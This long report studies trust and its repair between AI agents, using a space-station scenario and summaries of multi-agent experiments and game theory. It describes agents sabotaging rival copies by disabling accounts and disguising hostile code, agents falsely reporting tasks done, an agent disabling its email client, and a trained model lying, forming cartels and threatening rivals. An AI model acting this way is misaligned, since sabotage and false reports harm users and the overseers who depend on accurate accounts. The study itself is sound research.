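Supporters of wariness fear that agents will believe each other too easily, while supporters of records, verification and rules worry more that agents will believe each other too little and lose the benefits of working together. The station's life-support agent has made both mistakes. It was too trusting when it planned its scrubber schedule from a summary that omitted a fault, and too suspicious when it later doubted accurate voltage readings.

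In August 2026, Anthropic published three experiments that bear on this disagreement. They involved rival agents that misread each other's motives, an agent whose source lied to it, and groups that chose wrongly although their members held all the facts. Anthropic used only its own Claude models.

### Three copies and one codebase

In the staged conflict mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave three copies of one model four hours to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One copy had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. Each worked from its own virtual machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

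Each agent found that something kept interfering with its work, because the others were trying to install their own versions. But agents running each of the models soon assumed the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own code. They disabled rival accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised hostile code as another agent's. Each act of sabotage gave the other agents real evidence of hostility, much as precautions do in the spirals that Jervis described.

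An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, ranks Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 in truces.

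In many of the truces, the agents had worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They apologised in notes attached to their code, removed the sabotage and asked for a human. One agent running Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself. Anthropic blames the escalation in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

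The 98 percent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Anthropic counted some episodes as truces even though one agent had locked the others out before letting them back in.

These agents did not share a mission, because their instructions conflicted. At most one user could get the language they had asked for, however well the agents understood each other. The experiment therefore tests what agents do when they misread each other's motives, and it may not predict how agents with a fully shared mission would behave. At the station, showing the life-support agent its partner's instruction could settle most of the dispute, because both agents want the same result. In the codebase, a similar explanation would remove the suspicion but not the conflict.

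The critical blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) adds that the researchers created the conflict on purpose and gave the agents full control of the machines, which rarely happen together in normal use. It also notes that Anthropic released no formal paper or code, which makes the result hard to replicate. The experiment shows that suspicion can lead agents to commit sabotage without hostile instructions, but not how often this happens in practice. Security researcher Jeremiah Fowler considers the danger realistic. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, he says that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

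### A scout that lies

In the second experiment, one agent made ten to fifteen decisions about things it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scouts, scripted programs that each reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The researchers never told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

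Accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. The Sonnet models dropped to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Anthropic also compared the models with two fixed policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored the liar as soon as its reports contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models generally came closer to the policy that ignored the liar, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

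The LessWrong commentary objects that a lone liar is too easy to catch. A rule that ignored any scout contradicted by two others could exclude an honest scout if two scouts told the same lie. The commentary proposes a test with 30 to 50 sources, some of them colluding, and predicts that accuracy would collapse once enough sources colluded.

Real agents can also mislead a trusting partner with false reports that nobody scripted or intended as lies. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make agents with email accounts, files and lasting memory misbehave. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed it had not. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its whole email client to protect a secret and did not properly check that the secret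 was gone.

One bad partner can also ruin a group. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated agents managing a shared resource. Cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds without overusing it, but any kind of uncooperative behaviour could make the system collapse within one to seven rounds. Language-model defences meant to detect such behaviour missed some kinds almost entirely.

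### Facts that only one agent holds

Anthropic's third experiment was the group decision described in the first section. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Social psychologists call this design a hidden profile. The agents shared a goal and voted after discussing scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property.

Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models were right 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

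A group chooses correctly only if an agent sees that its private fact matters and mentions it, and the others give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. Anthropic presents the task as a test of whether agents will trust a lone dissenter, but the vote counts alone cannot show whether the groups rejected the decisive facts or never heard them.

Independent work suggests that agents often fail to mention facts that only they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks and also found a large gap between groups and a single agent with all the facts. The agents could use a fact once someone had disclosed it, but they consistently failed to bring out the critical ones. Simple rules for the discussion improved results substantially. People have a similar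 weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one member knew.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows that communication can also fail for reasons unrelated to trust. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each can honestly say only that there is a 50 percent chance the order is right. They can settle the question by sharing the connector types, but not by sharing their estimates. On 60 such problems, which also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, while sharing the underlying facts gave 60.

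In another of their tests, one agent held a table of service decisions and a second knew which entry mattered. Under a tight message limit, they answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked for the entry it needed, but only 74 when the first had to send entries without knowing the question. Even after receiving all 1,024 entries of a larger table, a model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until the researchers gave it more room to reason.

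The hidden-profile result is therefore weaker evidence against suspicion than it first appears. Making agents more trusting would not help a group that never hears the decisive fact. At the station, the life-support agent could not have discovered the fault by trusting its partner more, because its partner left the fault out. When a group hears the fact but ignores it, the agents may be conforming, and so be too credulous towards the majority as well as too suspicious of the dissenter.

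### Why one threshold cannot fix both errors

The scout experiment rewards an agent for doubting an unreliable source, while the hidden-profile experiment rewards a group for believing a dissenter. Anthropic concludes that adjusting agents' overall level of trust to fix one problem would make the other worse.

Suppose the life-support agent scores each report it receives for plausibility and acts on those above a threshold. It receives 100 true reports and 100 false ones. The true reports tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

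| Threshold | False reports accepted | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 50 | 7 |
| Low | 31 | 16 |
| High | 16 | 31 |
| Very high | 7 | 50 |

Moving from the very low threshold to the very high one prevents 43 false acceptances but causes 43 false rejections. The best threshold depends on how much is lost from each kind of error. Of the four thresholds, the very high one has the lowest total loss if acting on a false report is ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, and the very low one has the lowest if rejecting a true report is ten times as bad.

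The answer also depends on how reliable the partner is. If 900 of its reports are true and 100 are false, the very low threshold produces 113 errors and the very high one produces 457. Accepting every report would produce only 100. If rejecting a true report does as much harm as accepting a false one, suspicion of a generally reliable partner does more damage than credulity.

Both errors can fall together only if the agent gets better at telling true reports from false ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, measures this ability separately from the threshold:

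d′ = z(share of true reports accepted) − z(share of false reports accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. All four rows of the table have a d′ of about 1.5. If an independent meter raised d′ to 3, a threshold midway between the two groups would accept about 7 false reports and reject about 7 true ones.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to study how seven models responded when a simulated user disputed their answers. The user was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and applied the same kinds of pressure in both cases. The two GPT-6 models had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9 and often gave in when the user was wrong. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't check, five of the seven models gave in more readily, and four also became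 worse at telling correct objections from incorrect ones.

The researchers then told three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh look or checkable grounds supported the change. When users claimed authority, this cut Llama 3.3 70B's concessions to wrong users from 97 to 11 percent, but it also cut concessions to right users from 99 to 38 percent. If both errors do equal harm, the instruction reduces total harm only when the users who object are right less than about 59 percent of the time. Llama was the only one of the three that got better at telling right users from wrong ones, and Basta and colleagues say this was partly because it had previously given in to almost everyone. Agents may respond differently to peers than to users.

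Training can also increase suspicion at the expense of cooperation. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, it began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a broader "multi-agent security tax", in which stronger controls reduce harmful behaviour but also make collaboration less efficient.

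### What could tell the cases apart

Agents may already have some of the judgement they need but fail to use it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download, avoiding a scam listing or choosing a secure code change. Another model gave them either helpful or deliberately misleading advice. Misleading advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the models gave an average of −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Anthropic likewise concludes that its models understand that sources have their own incentives but don't act on this knowledge unless prompted.

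Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a program that had the model choose an action without seeing the advice, then separately rate the action the adviser recommended. The program followed the adviser only when its estimate of the adviser's usefulness exceeded its estimate of the model's ability. The table gives the approximate change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a model working alone.

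| | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Separate evaluation | −4.2 | +2.7 |

Without a remedy, taking advice was worthwhile only if more than about two thirds of advisers were helpful. Separate evaluation removed most of the harm from bad advice but also most of the benefit of good advice, which had nearly the same effect as ignoring the adviser. That is sensible for a model that can do the task alone, but the life-support agent can't detect battery faults without its partner.

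Evidence that an agent can check works better. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models nearly eliminated both errors: despite similar pressure, they never made the change without valid verification, and they made it for at least 98 percent of verified users. One of the five was Llama, which had given in at least 96 percent of the time when wrong users disputed its answers.

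When no such signal exists, an agent can still check whether a surprising report contradicts another observation or adds to it. The lying scout contradicted others that had seen the same thing. In a hidden profile, the dissenter's fact may conflict only with the others' conclusion, not with anything they know. A rule that discounts anyone who disagrees with the group would catch the scout but also discount the dissenter's fact. A better rule would discount a source only when others that observed the same thing contradict it. This rule doesn't protect against a partner that lies about something only it can see, so the agent should ask for the underlying evidence, such as raw sensor readings, before relying on such a report.

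The partner's record can also help if the agent keeps a separate record for each subject. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) proposes teaching agents to judge peers by past interactions with them, but warns that the agents may then rely too heavily on a peer that later fails or comes under an attacker's control.

Institutions can also make the distinction for an agent. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. An agent has no such court to appeal to and usually no reputation to lose, so at present it has to rely more on its own judgement.

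An agent deciding whether to trust a report should consider its content as well as its source. If the power agent wrongly warns of a fault, the life-support agent wastes some effort, but the crew could die if the power agent wrongly reports that all is well. The life-support agent should therefore be more willing to accept its partner's warnings than its reassurances.

Suppose the life-support agent receives 100 true and 100 false warnings, and the same numbers of reassurances, with scores distributed as in the threshold table. It loses 10 units each time it rejects a true warning or accepts a false reassurance, and 1 unit each time it accepts a false warning or rejects a true reassurance. With the best single threshold in the table, it loses 517 units in total. With a very low threshold for warnings and a very high one for reassurances, it loses 240. Using two thresholds this way works only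 while accepting a false warning does little harm. For example, the agent could respond to a doubtful warning by adding a safety margin to its schedule. If it ordered a shutdown each time, it would bring back the needless shutdowns that led the power agent's operators to withhold unconfirmed faults.

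## What makes a repair credible

After the missing fault report, the power agent could try to get its partner to rely on it again. It could apologise and promise to report every fault. It could give up something as compensation, such as part of its energy reserve, or it could report faults reliably for a few months. Its operators could also open its logs and instructions to inspection. Supporters of records would wait for the months of reliable reporting, supporters of verification would want the evidence from the inspection, and supporters of rules might accept the compensation. Wary agents would keep checking in any case.

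Which of these should count depends on what the breach put in doubt. If the life-support agent is only unsure why the report was missing, an explanation may be enough. If it doubts its partner's ability, it needs to see the partner perform. If it doubts the partner's intentions, it needs something a partner with bad intentions would be unlikely to provide.

### The value of a bare apology

An apology is evidence of trustworthiness only if a trustworthy partner is more likely to offer one than an untrustworthy partner. Suppose the life-support agent puts the probability that its partner will be candid from now on at 0.7. A candid partner would apologise 99 percent of the time, and a partner that planned to go on hiding faults would apologise 95 percent of the time. After an apology, the probability is

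(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.71

If the partner takes a step that 90 percent of candid partners but only 10 percent of concealing ones would take, the probability that it is candid rises to 0.95.

A language model can easily write a well-worded apology, whatever it does next, so its apologies probably belong in the first group. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, compared agents' apologies with their later conduct in 8,640 short games. They told two agents running the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each agent decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. Each then saw the other's message and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

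The four models differed greatly in whether they cooperated after apologising. After defecting alone, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73 percent of the games in which it had apologised and 41 percent of those in which it had not. After both agents had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often when it had apologised (49 percent) than when it had not (94 percent). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised for defecting alone and then almost always cooperated, but their partners cooperated only 66 and 46 percent of the time, respectively.

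An apology did not even reliably show who was at fault. When Mistral agents knew only the latest result, they apologised every time they had cooperated with a partner that defected. In all 30 of these games, both agents apologised and then both defected.

In some messages, Claude agents also proposed to "cooperate" by choosing the option that was in fact defection. A promise is more useful if it names an action that the partner can check, such as including every entry from the fault detector in the daily summary.

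Because the agents chose whether to apologise, these comparisons cannot show that the apologies caused anything. They do suggest that an agent could learn little from an apology unless it knew how its partner's model usually behaves after apologising. It would then be relying mainly on the model's record.

### When words are enough

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it uses no resources and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) summarises the standard theory that such messages can carry information when the two sides' interests are similar enough. The station's agents are in this position, since neither gains by making a false promise about the battery repair. If the life-support agent is confident that its partner's goal is to keep the station running well, it has good reason to believe the partner's promise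 to report faults in future.

Lorè and colleagues tested cheap talk on four small open models in repeated games, including a stag hunt. In half of the games, each agent sent its partner one sentence before every round. Agents that could send messages changed their action between rounds 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for those that could not. With messages, both agents also cooperated more often and scored higher.

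Only part of this effect came from what the messages said. When the researchers replayed the Qwen model's decisions with unrelated text in place of the partner's message, that text had more than half the steadying effect of the real message. The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done. In a few settings, including stag hunts that the prompt described as social or team interactions, messages made play less steady. Larger models may respond differently.

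An explanation helps most when the breach was innocent and the partner can check the account. The power agent could send the text of its instruction and the number of the log entry it had withheld. The life-support agent could then confirm the instruction with the operators and look up the entry in the log, so it could use the explanation even if it didn't trust the power agent at all.

An apology may also help repair trust in a way that evidence alone cannot. *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology* argues that many things, such as compassion, can justify forgiveness, but only an apology can earn it. The claim is about people, but apologies are also useful between machines. The power agent might not regard its omission as a breach, and contrite tit-for-tat fails when the two agents disagree about this. If the power agent acknowledges the breach, they agree on who owes what, and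 the power agent is less likely to respond to a period of extra checks with precautions of its own.

### Acts that an exploiter would avoid

When intentions are in doubt, an agent can reassure its partner with a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy system would lose too much by imitating. For this to work, trustworthy players must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation (Kydd, 2000, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*). If both were equally willing, the partner could not tell them apart by the risks they took.

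Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of Kydd's model and tested it on people. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. The scores in the second round are:

| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Player defects alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates alone | −1 | −1 |

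The first-round scores are the same numbers multiplied by α, which measures how much the first round matters. Each player believes the other is benign with probability t. Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round, and in the second round cooperate only with partners that cooperated in the first.

A hostile player that cooperates in the first round to hide its type gives up α points, whatever its partner does. It can then exploit a benign partner in the second round, which is worth 2t points on average. Pretending therefore has no net gain on average as long as α is at least 2t.

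A benign player that cooperates in the first round gains α if its partner is benign and loses α if its partner is hostile. It also gains 2t on average from cooperation in the second round. When t is below one half, it is willing to take the risk as long as α(1 − 2t) is no more than 2t. Cooperation therefore separates the two types when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If t is 0.25, the first round must matter at least half as much as the second, but no more than the second. With smaller stakes, hostile players would pretend to be benign, and with larger ones, benign players would be too afraid to cooperate. A suitable stake exists however low trust is, but the range narrows as trust falls. At t = 0.1, the first round's stakes must be between 0.2 and 0.25 times the second's, so two very suspicious agents would need to judge them almost exactly.

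Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all students, play the game for money. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But people needed more reassurance than the theory predicts. When players began with only a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

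A sacrifice is harder to define for an AI agent. In a second experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, agents could add compensation to an apology by taking on some of their partner's penalty points. The table shows what happened after only one agent defected.

| Model | Apologies with payment | Both cooperated after payment | Both cooperated after words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | only one case |
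| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | no cases |

Payment was associated with much more cooperation for Gemini and less for Claude. This was a weak test of costly signals because the payment was only a nominal loss. The agents saw the adjusted penalties before their next choice, but the penalties had no further effect and the game ended after that choice. In real deployments, the agent's principal may bear the loss, with no effect on the agent's own goals.

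An AI agent could send a better signal by giving up something that only an exploiter needs. For example, the power agent's side could offer to let the fault detector write directly to a shared log. The power agent could then no longer hide faults, which would be very little loss if it had planned to report them all. This meets Kydd's condition without wasting any resources, and the log would protect the life-support agent even if the offer had been insincere.

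### Making the first concession

Two agents that have begun to take precautions against each other may each wait for the other to stop first. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to end such a standoff, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. According to the news site Common Dreams (2022), one side announces a small conciliatory move and then makes it without waiting for a deal. If the other side reciprocates, the moves become larger.

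Suppose the life-support agent has been charging its backup cells every night and the power agent has capped its supply. The life-support agent could announce that on Tuesday night it will charge at half its usual rate, whatever the power agent does. The power agent can confirm this with its own meter. If the power agent then raises the cap slightly on Wednesday, the life-support agent can stop charging at night for the rest of the week. If the power agent leaves the cap alone, the life-support agent has lost half a night's charging.

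The advance announcement keeps the power agent from mistaking the move for a broken charger and gives it a promise it can check the next day. Two tit-for-tat players stuck in mutual defection would each wait for the other to cooperate, but GRIT requires one side to go first.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. A treaty banning such tests followed within two months. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center treats his initiative that year as an example of this approach and notes that he knew Osgood's book. But a single case cannot show how much the approach contributed, since the American and Soviet governments had just come through the Cuban missile crisis and had strong reasons to reach an agreement.

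Kydd's model suggests that very small concessions can start an exchange, but only larger ones provide much evidence of good intentions. A hostile partner could match the small ones while it waited for a better opportunity.

### Starting small

The same reasoning applies when two agents resume joint work. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes of their relationship together, and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start with low stakes and raise them. Good and bad partners quickly become distinguishable, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. According to a grant summary on Grantome, low early stakes can induce a partner with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat while cheating does little damage. The summary's example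 is countries that agree to reduce their weapons in phases.

A simple rule for raising the stakes is to fix the average loss that an agent will tolerate on each task. If the partner fails with probability 1 − r, where r is its estimated reliability, the largest acceptable stake is

stake = tolerated loss / (1 − r)

With a tolerated loss of 1 unit, the stake may be 5 at a reliability of 0.8, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Under the beta formula, the stake may be (s + f + 2)/(f + 1) after s successes and f failures. The allowed stake rises with each success by 1 unit if the partner has never failed, by half a unit after one failure, and by a third of a unit after two.

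A partner that has failed once reaches the 0.8 needed for the battery repair after seven successes on comparable joint tasks. The rule then allows a stake of up to 5, which is enough to replace a single battery module (possible loss 3) but not the whole bank at once (possible loss 30). Replacing the whole bank would require 57 successes.

A hostile partner could still behave well until the stake reached 100 and then betray. In the two-round model, a benign player with t at 0.25 can prevent this by making the second stake no more than twice the first, so that a hostile partner prefers to cheat in the first round. The model shows the danger of raising stakes too fast, though a two-round game can't directly give the right pace for a long mission.

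Small trials are simpler when the doubt is about ability. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies firms that give a new supplier in a developing country a trial order or pilot project to find out whether it could carry out a large one. A supplier that lacks the ability cannot choose to do well in the trial and fail later, so the trial can be as small as the firm likes, provided it requires the same skills as the large project.

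### How much an apology should cost

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) used simulations to find out how much an apologizer must give up for the apology to work. Their model has 100 players, who meet in pairs for an average of ten rounds. A player can give up 1 point in each round so that its partner gains 2. In the main simulations, players mistakenly do the opposite of what they intended in 1 or 10 percent of rounds.

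Before the first round, a player can give up 0.25 points to propose an agreement that both will always cooperate. A player who then defects owes its partner 4 points in compensation, and the agreement ends. Players sometimes copy higher-scoring players' strategies, so those strategies spread.

When players could not apologize, the most successful ones proposed agreements, kept to them, and defected in every remaining round once an agreement had broken down. This revenge produced more cooperation than there was in a population without agreements, but one accident could end cooperation for the rest of a relationship.

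The researchers then allowed a player who had defected to apologise by making a payment, after which the agreement continued. The outcome depended on whether the payment exceeded the 1 point a player saves by defecting. The table shows the score per round of a player who defects and apologises every time, against a partner who always cooperates. Two honest players score 1 point each.

| Price of an apology | Player who always defects and apologises | Cooperating partner |
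|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If players give up only 0.5 points to apologise, they gain by apologising falsely. In the simulations, players who continually defected and apologised took over, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had sustained. If an apology takes 1.5 points, a false apologiser would do better by cooperating. Players who cooperated, apologised for their accidents and forgave others were most successful when they gave up between 1 and 4 points to apologise, which is more than they gave up by cooperating but less than the compensation for a broken agreement. When mistakes were frequent, these players remained dominant up to about 7 points, beyond which revenge took over again.

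An honest player who spends points to set up the agreement needs a slightly higher minimum apology, above about 1.19 points, to have the advantage over a false apologiser who merely accepts it. When players could choose the size of the apology, those who demanded more than they would offer always did badly. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* adds that an outside authority such as the law could also set the size.

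The result suggests that, on the station, the power agent's side should lose more by apologizing than it gained from the omission. If withholding a fault saved the power team 3 units of disruption, a payment of 2 units would leave it 1 unit ahead, and it could gain by withholding the next fault too. The model also assumes that players notice every defection. If the life-support agent discovers only one omission in four, the payment would have to exceed 12 units. However, the simulations describe strategies that spread by imitation, and they provide no direct evidence about how two language models would respond to such payments.

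### A repair at the station

No published experiment appears to have tested a complete repair between AI agents, so some steps in the following procedure are based on experiments and others only on reasoning.

1. Both agents stop irreversible actions. Neither locks the other out, deletes records or drains an emergency reserve while they investigate, and the crew's air and heating stay on the last settings that both accepted. This step rests on reasoning: an agent can afford to wait for evidence only if its partner cannot use the delay to take control.

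2. They compare logs to find where their histories parted. At 09:10 on Monday, the detector recorded a voltage dip in a battery bank, and only the power agent read the entry. At 18:00 it left the fault out of its summary, and five minutes later the life-support agent scheduled its scrubbers. The histories parted at 09:10, almost nine hours before the misleading summary. The agents should exchange the entries themselves, from a log that neither can alter, rather than their conclusions. Experiments support this, since Chu and Shen's agents solved more problems by sharing facts than by combining estimates.

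3. They classify the breach by its cause. If the power agent never received the entry or misread it, the cause was an error. If it read the entry and an instruction told it to withhold the fault, the cause was a conflicting instruction. If it had no such instruction and hid the fault anyway, it concealed the fault on its own initiative. Engineers can test the explanation by giving a similar fault to 20 fresh copies with the instruction and 20 without it. If only the copies with the instruction omit the fault, the instruction is almost certainly the cause. This test rests on ordinary experimental reasoning. The need for it has some support from Anthropic's staged conflicts, in which agents mistook conflicting instructions for deliberate sabotage.

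4. The operators remove the cause. They tell the power agent to report unconfirmed faults and label them as unconfirmed, and they tell the life-support agent never to order a shutdown because of one. The power agent hands over every report it has withheld, and the engineers repeat their test. Experiments support this step, since new instructions substantially improved the agents' conduct in Paliskara and colleagues' clinic.

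5. The agents agree on what each will disclose. The life-support agent has to announce when it will charge its backup cells, since secrecy on its side has also caused trouble. If either must keep the details of an entry private, it at least discloses that the entry exists. This step rests on reasoning.

6. They resume work with small stakes and extra checks. They replace one battery module at a time, and the life-support agent compares every summary with the detector's log. It counts a summary as a success only after this check. Watson's theory supports low initial stakes, and Yoder and Haynes's experiment gives some support for choosing them carefully, but only among people.

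7. Before work resumes, they set the condition for lifting the checks. For example, once 37 faults in a row have appeared in the summaries, the estimated reliability is 0.95 despite the one recorded failure. The life-support agent then checks one summary in ten at random, and returns to checking all of them after any new omission. Engineers can supply test faults if real ones are too rare. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but Chen provides evidence for fixing them in advance. Language models in those experiments regained trust more slowly than they had first formed it, and two failures close together kept them suspicious for longer than two failures far apart. An instruction that hid several faults in one week could therefore leave a lasting suspicion even after the operators had withdrawn it.

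8. The agents inform their principals. Both teams and the crew receive an account of the breach, its cause and the changes. The power agent's operators must hear of the problem by step 4, because only they can withdraw the instruction. This step rests on reasoning about who has the authority to approve the repair.

The power agent could apologize at the second or third step, when it can say exactly what it left out and why. An earlier apology might be for the wrong thing.

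### When to refuse a repair

The principals should refuse to restore reliance if they cannot find or remove the cause of a breach. Someone may have altered the logs, the partner's developer may refuse inspection, or the partner may still hide test faults after the supposed cause is gone. A false answer to a direct question is much stronger grounds for refusal than an omission, because a conflicting instruction to keep something private doesn't require an agent to lie about it.

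If the cause is probably gone, the decision depends on how much work each mistake would lose. Suppose replacing the power agent would lose 40 units of work and another hidden fault would lose 200. Repair is the better choice if the chance of another hidden fault is below 20 percent. After 20 test faults without an omission, the beta formula gives a chance of 1 in 22, or about 5 percent, that the agent will omit the next one. That estimate applies only to faults like those in the tests.

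Some stakes are too high for any practical record of success to justify trust. If an agent accepts an expected loss of at most 1 unit, a partner that has failed once would need 19,997 successes before the agent could risk 10,000 units on it. For such a task, the station needs a safeguard that works even if the partner fails.

Replacement helps only if the new system doesn't share the cause of the breach. A fresh copy of the power agent with the old instruction would hide the next unconfirmed fault too. If the two teams' aims conflict and neither will change its instructions, the operators should separate the systems instead, perhaps by giving life support its own batteries. The agents would then lose whatever they could have gained by working together.

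The principals can also separate the agents for a single task. The power agent's voltage readings were accurate throughout, so it could keep supplying them while a simple program sent fault reports straight from the detector. The principals should make these decisions themselves, except in an emergency. If the life-support agent could remove its partner whenever it judged that a repair had failed, the power agent would have a reason to lock the life-support agent out first.

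## Whether trust between current AI systems recovers

Repairing the power agent achieves little if the life-support agent keeps checking every report after the cause of the omission is gone, and it is dangerous for the life-support agent to stop checking while the cause remains. The four views differ on what should restore trust, but the operators also need to know whether trust is in fact restored by a run of good reports, proof that something has changed, or perhaps just friendly talk.

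### Paying to check a partner

The most direct evidence comes from experiments Chen published in June 2026. Four agents share a locked room and can escape only if one of them volunteers the correct four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle, which supplies one part of the password. For the other three, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

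In each round an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that escapes keeps its unspent coins as its score, so every check lowers the score it can get.

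Three of the agents run the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that determines when it answers wrongly. This scripted partner always holds the fourth puzzle, so an agent that pays to see that puzzle is checking the partner. Nobody tells the other agents about the partner's errors, so they can only infer them, for example from a second, conflicting answer to the fourth puzzle or from a volunteer's death.

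Some models check often regardless of their partner, so Chen also had each model play without any memory of earlier games. Chen used these runs as a baseline and measured trust as the drop in checks below it when the agents carried forward a summary of past games. The table shows the average number of checks per game for the six models.

| Model | Without memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
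|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent when their partner was always right. GPT-5.4 mini also checked somewhat less, though the paper contradicts itself on whether chance could explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

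A check took one coin in every condition, yet most of the models checked more when the partner had failed. This suggests that the agents had not simply learned that checks use up coins.

### How trust broke

The clearest test of broken trust used a partner that answered correctly in three games, wrongly in the next two, and correctly in the last six. In the games this partner got right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks, compared with 1.3 for a partner that never failed. Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2. Both models still checked less than they did without memory, so the failures removed only part of their trust.

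Chen concludes that an error in the first game, before any trust had formed, held back the trust a reliable partner would have earned. That conclusion fits Opus and GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as often as it would have checked a stranger. It doesn't fit Sonnet, which checked no more often than it did with a perfect partner.

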